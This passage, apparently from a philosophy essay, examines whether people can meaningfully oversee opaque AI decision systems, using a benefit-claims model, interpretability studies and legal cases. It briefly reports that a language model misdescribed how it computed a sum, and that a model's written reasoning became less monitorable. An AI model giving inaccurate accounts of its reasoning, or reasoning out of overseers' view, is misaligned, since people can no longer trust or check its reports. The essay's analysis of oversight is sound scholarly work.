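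The handwritten zero example also isn't enough to support the claim that people *could not* have formed the network's abstractions. People might grasp a pattern once someone pointed it out, even if nobody would think of it unaided. Fazi often writes "at present" when she describes machine abstractions as beyond human representation, which is compatible with people learning to represent them later.

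*How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain* (Pavone and Plebe, 2021) adopts Fazi's thesis and supports it with physical differences between computers and brains. For example, computers conduct electricity through metals and semiconductors while brains use ions, and mammals have hundreds of types of neuron. These differences are real, but they are poor evidence of untranslatability, because an abacus and a pocket calculator can both represent the number 95 despite having almost no physical parts in common.

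### What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of length √2, and no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side.

In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. They argued that when one theory replaces another, some terms in each may have no exact equivalent in the other. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun and moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the sun. No modern word means exactly what "planet" meant to Ptolemy. Critics accused both philosophers of making scientific progress irrational, because their view seemed to rule out comparing rival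 theories. Both replied that such comparisons were possible but harder than earlier philosophers had supposed.

Kuhn also distinguished translation from interpretation. Translating a term means finding an equivalent in one's own language, while interpreting it means making it intelligible, if necessary by learning it from scratch. A student can quickly learn how Ptolemy used "planet" without having a modern word for it. Fazi uses this distinction to criticise explainable AI for treating interpretation as translation.

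But the distinction weakens the case against oversight. If the benefit model used a pattern with no English name, the caseworker might learn to recognise it, as a historian learns an obsolete chemistry. She could then follow the model's grounds without translating them. Fazi can rule this out only with the more radical notion of incommensurability she says she wants to develop, in which the two sides don't share even the human world that Kuhn's scientists had in common.

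### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable scheme?

Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. He identified conceptual schemes with languages, or with sets of languages that people can translate into one another. If someone claimed to have found a language that nobody could ever translate, we would need a reason to think it was a language and not just noise. Davidson thought we could have no such reason unless we could translate at least some of it.

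Davidson argues that partial failure of translation doesn't help the relativist either. To interpret a speaker at all, we have to assume that most of what she believes is true by our own standards. If some of her sentences then sound odd, we can suppose that she has different concepts, or the same concepts and different beliefs, and nothing determines which is right. Kuhn's scientists before and after a revolution might therefore be, in Davidson's words, "only words apart".

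Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, turns this argument against a later claim of Fazi's. She wrote that a language model builds a world of its own out of relations among representations, rather than referring to the world. Denson objects that we understand most of what such a model writes. We can even identify its hallucinations as false, which we could not do unless they were about the same things we talk about. He concludes that the model's language belongs to our world, however strange the machinery that produces it.

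Fazi answered in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*. She thinks Davidson attacked a position that Kuhn and Feyerabend never held. Kuhn later described incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms and not whole languages, and Fazi maintains that she never ruled out comparison. She also rejects Davidson's assumption that to interpret is to translate. She argues that hallucinations are errors only for the people who read them, since the model continues a text in a probable way whether or not the result is true. People and models exchange text without necessarily exchanging its meaning. Fazi therefore counts three worlds: the human one, the machine's, and a third that the two might come to share.

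Davidson's argument does little to weaken the claim about deep networks in *Beyond Human*, because the argument is about speakers, and the numbers inside a network are not utterances. Denson similarly remarks that there is no failure of translation between English and a model's internal vectors, because the vectors were never a language. Engineers can also have evidence that a network represents something before they know what it represents. If removing a pattern of activity makes the network's predictions worse, the pattern contributed to them. So engineers could detect a representation even if it were untranslatable.

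However, if incommensurability is local, as Fazi replies, it can't show that *no* computational decision is open to human assessment, which is what the five-step argument concludes. It would show at most that some parts of some models are not open to it, and someone would have to find out which parts. Her point about hallucinations doesn't help the critic of oversight either. If the benefit model refuses a claimant who is entitled to the money, the refusal is wrong by the law's standard, even if the score was consistent with everything else in the model.

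### Features without a human concept

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) doubts that deep networks have concepts in the full sense, partly because of the odd mistakes they make. He argues that they have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people but that break down in certain circumstances. This more modest account makes it easier to say what would count as evidence about what networks have learned.

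The second half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to his questioners' unconscious movements. Engineers use the name for a network that succeeds by picking up an accidental clue in its data and then fails elsewhere. Boge examines the opposite case, in which a network finds a feature that does generalise but that no human has a concept for. He discusses AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In about two thirds of the test cases in a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements, but researchers did not learn from them how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

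A benefit office's model might combine a claimant's postcode, age and gaps between appointments into a pattern that predicts past decisions very well. If nobody has a concept for the pattern, the caseworker can't tell from the model alone whether the pattern is a real sign of incapacity or reflects a habit of one local office. Boge adds, though, that people do not have the relevant concept *yet*. Whether they could acquire it is partly an empirical question.

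Some evidence suggests that networks use features that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took a standard set of photographs in ten categories. They changed each one very slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the labels looked like mistakes, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would have given 10%. The network must have learned from patterns that are invisible to people but do distinguish dogs from ships.

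This is better support for Fazi than the handwritten zero, because people could not see those patterns. But people can understand things they can't see, such as X-rays. The same experiments showed that engineers can train networks to depend much more on features that people can see, usually with some loss of accuracy. An office that wanted to understand the grounds for its model's decisions could accept that loss.

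### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays it far better than any human. If people can learn a concept after the machine has formed it, then whatever made that concept hard to understand was not a difference in kind from human concepts.

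The researchers searched the network's internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from inferior ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games. Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and solved new puzzles. The researchers gave them no verbal explanation of the concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

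The grandmasters seem to have learned the concepts from examples, as Kuhn thought people learn an unfamiliar theory, without anyone having to translate them into words first. That counts against the claim that a machine's abstractions are beyond human understanding simply because the machine formed them on its own.

The result shows that some of the gap can be bridged, but it gives no estimate of how much. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A player can also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's. The researchers had also discarded most of their candidate concepts because the weaker network couldn't learn them. Those concepts might be noise, or they might include the kind of abstraction Fazi has in mind.

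### Do separately trained models converge?

Fazi's argument would also be less plausible if very different systems tended to represent the world in similar ways, because that might mean that the world itself strongly constrains which abstractions work. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed something like this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Using captioned photographs, they compared which photographs a vision model represented as most similar with which captions a language model represented as most similar. The better the language model, the more the two sets of similarities overlapped, even though one model had been trained on pictures and the other on text. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

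A later test found that some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several standard similarity scores rise when a network gets wider or deeper, even if it is no more similar to the network it is being compared with. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

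Translation between models can still work surprisingly well. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system that converts one model's numerical representation of a text into another model's, without training on any text represented by both. The converted vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the true ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

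None of this directly compares machines with people, and two models could agree yet both be alien to us, particularly if their developers trained them in similar ways. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, and derived similar judgements from an image-recognition network. People relied mainly on what the objects were, such as animals or food, while the network relied much more on how they looked. Some of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but on closer comparison they differed substantially from the human dimensions they resembled.

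The overlap is therefore partial, which fits local incommensurability better than complete convergence or complete separation. It also suggests a practical danger, because a caseworker who sees the label "work capacity" on part of a model may assume that it means what she means by those words.

### Looking inside language models

Researchers in interpretability try to find out what the internal parts of a trained network represent and how they produce its output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is a particularly detailed example. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in a text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as numbered fragments, not individual letters. To break the line in the right place, it has to track how many characters it has used, work out the line width, and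 predict whether the next word will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that twists through a space of about six dimensions. Another curve represents the line width. Parts of the model rotate one curve against the other so that they align when the end of the line is near. The researchers tested this explanation by altering the count inside the model, which changed where it predicted the line would end. They also inserted characters that disrupted the count, producing something like an optical illusion.

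People can understand the description of a model counting characters by rotating curves in six dimensions, even though no person counts that way, and the description correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers interfered with the model. Contrary to Fazi's suspicion, there was something to explain behind the numbers in this case, and human words and diagrams were adequate to explain it. However, the task was unusually favourable because the researchers knew in advance that the model had to track a count, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of the quantities a model should track when it assesses a disability claim.

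Results on harder tasks have been less consistent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the same model produced its answers to a range of prompts, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. That success rate is a poor basis for a public authority that owes every claimant an explanation, but it is weak evidence of what future methods will achieve.

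An explanation can also be too easy to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm, in which researchers map parts of the network onto steps of the algorithm and check that changes to one match changes to the other. They proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. They even obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, so the explanation came from the mapping rather than the network. This gives Fazi a better argument than the absence of common experience does, because a fluent translation may be the translator's invention. The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, but this requires assuming that the network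 stores information in a simple way.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that this written reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, so reading it may not let users avoid these difficulties.

### Are people any more transparent?

The parity objection is especially strong for opacity, because people often don't know why they decided as they did. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but when the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them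 the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, many explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected.

Language models can similarly misreport how they reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

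When a judge or an official explains a decision, we accept an account in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons. We don't ask which neurons fired, and we couldn't use the answer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* that we should generally want the same sort of account from an algorithm, and that demanding a full description of its inner workings holds it to a standard that no human meets.

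In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for some situations. One can see why. The caseworker has a good idea of how her colleagues tend to err, because she is a person too and has worked beside them. If one of them refuses a claim on a Friday afternoon, she knows to look for haste. She has no such knowledge of a network, which may handle a thousand files sensibly and then respond to a feature that no colleague would notice. An office may also apply one model to every claimant, so a hidden fault can do more damage than one official's bad habit.

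Even if a higher standard is justified, the parity objection is a problem for the linking premise. Human officials supervise one another without access to each other's real grounds, and sometimes to their own. If full supervision requires such access, nobody has ever fully supervised a person, and the conclusion applies to people as well as computers. A defender can reply that human reasons are at least of a type that other humans can assess, even when someone misreports them. That reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that people differ from computers because we can see how people reach their decisions.

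A stronger objection is that models are more open to inspection than brains. An engineer can copy a model, read every number in it, change one entry in a claimant's file and run it again, or switch off one part and see what happens. An official asked to decide the same claim repeatedly would remember it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that progress in interpretability and related fields may eventually allow a kind of substantive verification that is impossible with human administrators. He presents this as speculative and separate from the legal reforms he thinks agencies could adopt with current systems.

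Access of this kind is a real advantage, and it undermines any simple contrast between transparent people and opaque machines. But much of it helps with checking more than with following. If the caseworker changes the claimant's sex in the file and the score stays at 0.31, she has learned that this entry made no difference here, not why the score is low. To get from access to understanding, she still needs the sort of explanation that Gurnee and colleagues found for line breaks. (Whether explanations actually help overseers to make better decisions is a question for experiments, and whether one may trust a reliable system that nobody understands is a separate matter.)

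### An opacity premise in court

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on opacity in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights organisation against the law on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' details to a national unit, which uses computers to compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for terrorism and serious crime. An official must then review each match by non-automated means. This review matters because, as the Court noted, at least five out of six people whom the automated processing flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

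The Court held that the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. Its main reason was that the directive requires pre-determined criteria, and criteria that a system changes by itself are not pre-determined. It added that, given how artificial intelligence works, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. Using such technology could therefore make the individual review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

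The Court's argument resembles the five-step one, in that an official can't properly review a match because she can't know its grounds. But the Court claimed only that understanding *might* be impossible, and it didn't need to decide whether the obstacle was secrecy, scale or an untranslatable representation. A judge who has to protect passengers today can reasonably treat the obstacle as decisive, even if better tools might remove it in ten years.

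However, the opacity argument doesn't quite match the systems that the Court excluded, which are those that change their own criteria. A simple weighted sum that readjusts its weights every night does this, yet anyone can read its current weights. A deep network may be thoroughly opaque even if its weights are frozen after training. If opacity prevents review, the Court should be more concerned about the frozen network than the weighted sum.

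Review can still be useful when an official can't tell why the program flagged a passenger. She can look at his records, find that he was flying to his sister's wedding, and let him go. This check on the result protects him from a false match, but it doesn't help him argue in court that the criteria were unlawful, for example because they singled out people of his religion. That argument requires someone to be able to find out what the criteria were.

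## Reasons, answerability and the human decision

Even if the caseworker could follow every step of the benefit model, she would learn only what caused the score. A claimant who asks why the office refused him usually wants the reasons for the refusal. A reason for a decision is a consideration that counts in favour of it, and people can argue about whether it really does.

### What the ten hours do in the model

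The ten recorded hours of work a week contributed −0.90 to the claim's total. Suppose officials had also happened to refuse slightly more of the claims that arrived on a Friday, so training gave Friday a weight of −0.20. The model adds both numbers in the same way, and nothing in the weighted sum shows that only the hours of work could be a reason to refuse a disability benefit. The caseworker can tell the difference because she knows what the benefit is for.

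The hours can also stop being much of a reason against the claim if the caseworker learns that they were unpaid help in a rehabilitation workshop, but the model still subtracts 0.90 for them. A designer could add an entry for unpaid therapeutic hours with a weight of +0.09 each, which would cancel the effect and raise the score to about 0.52. The corrected model would get this claim right, but it would still misjudge someone whose old employer pays him for ten hours out of kindness, although he can no longer do the job.

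So the simple model doesn't treat the hours as a reason, because it responds to them in the same way even when they no longer support a refusal. A designer could keep adding entries until the score changed in every case where a good official would change her mind. On the intentional account of agency, such a model would have reasons of its own only if it had beliefs and aims. The claimant may care less about whether it has them than about whether the result changes when it should.

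Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, distinguishes two things people want from an explanation. A description gives the features and logic that actually produced a decision, and a justification gives features and logic that would support it. Critics of machine decisions usually want the two to match, which she calls an aligned explanation. Suppose another claimant works ten hours in a shop, and his claim scores 0.48 because it arrived on a Friday. On a Thursday it would have scored 0.52. A refusal letter that cited only his hours might offer a respectable justification, but it would omit the effect of the arrival day. He could not use the letter to predict how the office would treat a similar claim or to discover that he had grounds for a complaint.

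### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand more than having a soldier press a button. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a general theory, adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

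The theory has two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a decision-making system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. Writers on the theory use "reasons" to include people's plans and values as well as legal and social norms. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

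"System" here means the technology together with the people and rules around it. The benefit model alone fails the tracking condition, because none of its scores depend on what kind of work the claimant did. The office as a whole can still meet the condition if a caseworker calls the workshop before each refusal takes effect and what she hears can change the result, since the office then responds to the difference between work and therapy. If she signs every refusal without reading it, the office fails the condition too.

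The head of the unit could satisfy the tracing condition if she knew that the model had no field for the kind of work, could suspend its use, and accepted that she must answer for its mistakes. Naming a junior clerk on a form would not be enough. Kozlovski explains, in discussing the fatal Uber crash, that the person responsible needs suitable training and a practical way to act on that responsibility.

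The theory doesn't settle how much she has to understand. If she must know the model's inner logic, a deep network may be too opaque for anyone to meet the condition. If she only needs to know how the model typically behaves and where it fails, a good record of tests might be enough. Santoni de Sio has since written that explaining the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility, which favours the less demanding reading.

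Neither condition requires the system to resemble the person who controls it. Tracking requires results to change with the reasons, and a process without any understanding can meet that requirement if people arrange it well. Someone who accepts the five-step argument can reply that such control isn't *full* supervision in the sense of premise (3), but Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require full supervision.

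### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski objects that the tracking condition seems to assume that weighing the relevant reasons will either favour one option or produce an exact tie. Suppose the benefit office has one place left on a rehabilitation course. One applicant is younger and more likely to return to work, while the other is in more pain. Perhaps neither has the stronger claim. Their claims needn't be equal either. If they were, any small addition to one of them, such as an extra day on the waiting list, would settle the matter, and such an addition doesn't seem to.

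The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that most choices are like this, with reason permitting several options and requiring none of them, as when someone could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. A model that scores the two applicants must rank one above the other or declare a tie. If it gives them 0.62 and 0.61, the ranking may only reflect how someone chose to put pain and job prospects on a single scale, even though it looks like a finding about who deserves the place.

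Kozlovski considers three proposals for putting tracking into practice. Herman Veluwenkamp would have systems respond only to good reasons, not to whatever motivates their users, but good reasons often fail to settle a choice. Another proposal limits in advance which reasons a system considers, but the remaining reasons may still not settle the choice. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose to order reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. In their example, a self-driving car lets its owner steer because she wants to, then takes over when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, since her wish to steer must give way to the more distant aim of safety. Kozlovski doubts that reasons in general can be placed on such a scale. An officer responding to a mutiny must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose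 that a calculation could reveal the best punishment.

This also makes it harder to answer for a decision. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient and cites her age, the doctor still can't explain why she should get it instead of a patient favoured by other considerations. To explain that, the doctor would have to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

The objection exposes a real gap in the theory, but it applies to people as well as computers. An official filling the last place on the course faces the same two applicants and the same reasons. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. This is an attractive account of choosing a career, but less so of decisions in public office, where the losing applicant could fairly ask why an official's personal commitment should count against him. A lottery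 might be fairer, and a computer could run one.

A modest repair would be to say that a system tracks reasons if it never selects an option that the reasons rule out, and leaves any remaining choice to a person or a fair procedure. Kozlovski mentions a similar suggestion, that systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice, but worries that they might then be of little use. The system would also have to recognise such cases, and close scores for two options don't show that the reasons leave the choice open.

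### Control before the event

Wood (2026) criticises the demand that a person be able to guide or stop a system while it acts. He writes mainly about weapons and argues that some definitions of meaningful human control amount to a disguised ban on autonomous systems. In his view, commanders who cannot recall a weapon after launch can still control it by setting limits and targeting parameters beforehand. Such a weapon may be "will-extending", meaning that it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which take the place of the user's will.

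The distinction works well for the benefit office. If the law sets an income ceiling and the computer refuses every claimant above it overnight, the refusals carry out a decision people have already made. If the office lets the model settle whether workshop help counts as work, and nobody there has considered the question, the office has handed the decision to the model. Whether someone had already decided the question matters more than whether a caseworker was watching at the time.

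Wood also offers a counterexample to the tracking condition. A smart thermostat learns to keep an office at the temperature its owner finds comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, but Wood maintains that it is still under the owner's control, and that the owner is at fault for forgetting his guest.

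This seems right about control in the ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the owner is part of the system, so the system did fail to respond to a relevant reason, and his control was not *meaningful*. The disagreement is then partly about what "control" means. Wood describes the power to direct a device, while the tracking condition also concerns whether people use that power well. A claimant needs the office both to have this power and to use it well, since an office with complete power over its model could still use it to refuse people entitled to the money.

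Wood assumes throughout that the people who deploy a system act in good faith and try to obey the law, because otherwise, he argues, there is little point in discussing rules for them. This assumption may be reasonable when asking whether a weapon could ever be permissible. It is less helpful for public administration, where one purpose of oversight is to catch an office whose targets reward the wrong result.

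### Bearing the weight of a decision

Even when a system is well controlled, there may be nobody who has considered a particular claimant. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that some decisions need a human decision-maker even if a computer would always reach the same conclusion as human experts. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient.

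Susienka's argument relies on recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. She argues that showing this respect requires someone to endorse the judgement for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for his life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, someone who only reports a computer's result doesn't bear that weight, and the computer can't, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She adds that people who have to apply a law to someone in front of them keep asking whether the law is a good one, and lose this habit if they hand the task over.

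Because Susienka grants that the computer is right, evidence of its accuracy can't refute her. She is also less absolute than Weizenbaum. She accepts that someone who has suffered from biased judges might reasonably prefer an AI, and she wants public debate to settle which decisions to protect. However, she overstates her case in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. If nine in ten patients recover from an illness, that rate is useful to a patient about whom we know nothing else. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that someone ought to look for the facts that a statistic omits, such as what the claimant was doing in the workshop.

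In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson appeal to equality instead. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should also be open to judgement. Jurors who convict someone know that they could one day be the defendant. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted an argument that would still hold once machines were more accurate than people.

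Unlike the model, the caseworker could lose her health and apply for the same benefit. But it is unclear how realistic this reversal of roles has to be. A judge with a large private fortune will probably never need a disability benefit. If it is enough that he could need one in principle, the requirement does little to make him see the claimant as an equal, but if he must run a real risk of needing one, many human judges fail the requirement. Lawmakers are also subject to the rules they make, so a computer that applied the eight-hour rule would be applying a judgement that people had made about themselves as well as others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that somebody still has to decide whether the rule fits the case. It is hard to identify anyone who made that decision when a learned model is used.

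### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that people make many judgements before a model classifies anyone. Those who demand a human decision are asking for human judgement after the model has produced its result, and they need to explain why that moment matters.

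Whoever set the benefit office's threshold made one such earlier judgement, a value judgement that applied to every claimant. If the scores are accurate probabilities that a claim is valid, a threshold of 0.50 treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. Suppose the office thought a wrongful refusal was three times as bad. Granting a claim that scores *p* would risk a harm of 1 with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing it would risk a harm of 3 with probability *p*. Granting is therefore better when *p* is above 0.25, so the claim that scored 0.31 would succeed.

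Huq argues that the values people cite in favour of human decisions, such as equality and dignity, support a right to a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. If a model is biased, the office should correct it, and officials are biased too. An official can treat a claimant as a number, and giving someone a quick answer sometimes shows more respect than making them wait. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

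Cox recounts a case that appears to support human review. Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, and the error was corrected only because one conscientious official checked it. Huq responds to such cases by arguing that reviewing a file can help immediately without being the best long-term arrangement, since a better system would no longer make the mistake. This is a fair point about where to spend money, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

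Huq made an exception for decisions that involve morally charged judgements. Cox observes that this exception depended partly on what machines could not do in 2020. Language models can now write plausible legal opinions and discussions of ethics, so Huq's reasoning might extend to some of the decisions he excluded.

Huq's argument is effective against people who want human decisions because they expect them to be better. It is much less effective against Susienka, who doesn't claim that they are. Huq could raise the parity objection, since a bored official shows no more recognition than a computer does. Susienka could answer that only the official has a duty to show recognition but, as with judgement, that duty helps claimants only if officials often fulfil it.

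### Cox's coin and the better machine

Cox agrees with neither side. She first argues that the demand for aligned explanations gives us no reason to prefer human judges. In her hypothetical case, Turner diverts a runaway self-driving car away from a crowded junction and it hits Primo, a cyclist, who sues. The judge is equally torn between two theories of what he ought to do. Under one, Primo must win because nobody may use him merely as a means of saving others, while under the other, Turner must win because public necessity is a complete defence. Each theory implies that the case is clear and that ruling the other way would be a serious mistake.

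Cox argues that the judge may rationally toss a coin but shouldn't admit it in his opinion, because both theories imply that a ruling based on a coin is wrong. So he publishes the reasons provided by the theory that won the toss, although they didn't settle the case. Cox believes the same mismatch between the published reasons and what settled the case arises when a judge finds one theory more likely than the other and uses a subtler method than a coin. This version of the parity objection applies even to an honest judge with perfect insight into his own mind.

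It is less clear that such a judge has to conceal anything. He could truthfully write that he was unsure which theory was correct, without claiming that the law itself was evenly balanced. If he publishes only the winning theory's reasons, he can still defend them when somebody challenges him. This is answerability without alignment, and it may be all a claimant can expect from a caseworker.

Cox then considers the argument for better-performing machines. She argues that a right to a "better" decision is worth little if we don't know what would make a decision better. Developers usually handle this uncertainty by building in the standard that seems most likely to be right. Cox gives two kinds of case in which this is a mistake, and both could arise in the benefit office.

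In one case, the office is 51% confident that it may either grant or refuse claims like the workshop claim, and 49% confident that it must grant them. Granting is acceptable on both views, but a model built on the more likely view might refuse, risking a mistake for no benefit. In the other case, the office is 90% confident that granting would be a minor mistake and 10% confident that refusing would be a grave injustice. If the injustice is 50 times as bad as the minor mistake, refusing has an expected harm of 0.10 × 50 = 5, and granting has an expected harm of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. The office should therefore grant the claim, but a model that followed the more likely view would refuse it.

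The figure of 50 is an assumption, and Cox acknowledges that rival theories may share no scale for comparing what is at stake. When such figures are available, a program could keep both views and do this sum as easily as a person. Her objection therefore applies to machines with one fixed standard, not to computation in general. She recognises this. Engineers are working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives, and she thinks machines might even help judges work through this kind of uncertainty.

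For Cox, the main question is whether to resolve such uncertainty once for many cases or separately for each. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate in an emergency, so its designers have to decide in advance. Courts exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. Disability claims fall in between. Thousands of them are alike, but a new fact in a file can change how plausible a standard looks, or how much depends on it. This is a good reason to leave some decisions open until someone has looked at the facts, and an equally good reason not to make human caseworkers apply the eight-hour rule without exceptions.

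### Approval and authorship

Philosophers distinguish several senses in which someone can be responsible for a decision. People are *accountable* for a decision if others may properly blame or praise them for it. They are *answerable* for it if others may properly ask for their reasons and they must stand by those reasons. A decision is *attributable* to people if it reflects their own values.

Kozlovski applies these senses to a case from a 2022 paper by Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel and colleagues. Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects an applicant because an accredited system recommends it. He has no way of knowing that the system is biased against Black women. Baum and colleagues argue that he isn't directly to blame for the discrimination. Kozlovski adds that he can't answer for it either. Herbert can explain why he trusted the system but not why it recommended rejecting the applicant, so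 he does little more than pass on its recommendation.

A caseworker who signs a refusal of the disability claim because it scored 0.31 is in Herbert's position. She has not considered the claim herself. If she rings the workshop and grants the benefit, she can give her reasons and defend them. She can also do this if she investigates and concludes that the office should refuse the claim. The outcome then matches the model's output, but the decision is hers, and she can answer for it without knowing any of the model's weights.

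The case for human decision-makers therefore shows that approving a decision without understanding it doesn't make someone its author, but it doesn't show that oversight fails. An office could test its model thoroughly, limit it sensibly and correct it promptly even if nobody there had considered any particular refusal. A caseworker could think carefully about every claim that reached her and never discover that the model was wrongly granting benefits in other cases. Susienka can still object that the well-supervised office wrongs the people it refuses, but that objection is about what the office owes them, not about what humans can supervise.

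She does doubt that people with the power to override a system will often use it, because of psychological pressure and the incentives around them. If she is right, fewer signatures represent real decisions than offices claim. However, an office can change those incentives.

Authorship also takes a lot of staff time. If an office receives 3,000 claims a month and a caseworker needs half an hour to consider each one properly, the work takes 1,500 hours, or about ten full-time staff, and the model saves very little. An office could reduce this work by requiring an author only for refusals, since few people who receive a benefit complain that nobody considered their claim carefully.

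### Gaps, scapegoats and signatures

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible only if they could know and control what it would do. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, perhaps neither can know or control this. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

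One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A manager who introduces a model that retrains itself every month can't predict which claimants it will wrongly refuse, but she can predict that it will wrongly refuse some. We can blame her if she provides no way to appeal. Similarly, many legal systems make the keepers of dangerous animals pay for injuries they could not have foreseen in detail. This reply deals with accountability much better than with answerability, because compensation and an apology would not tell the claimant why the office had refused him.

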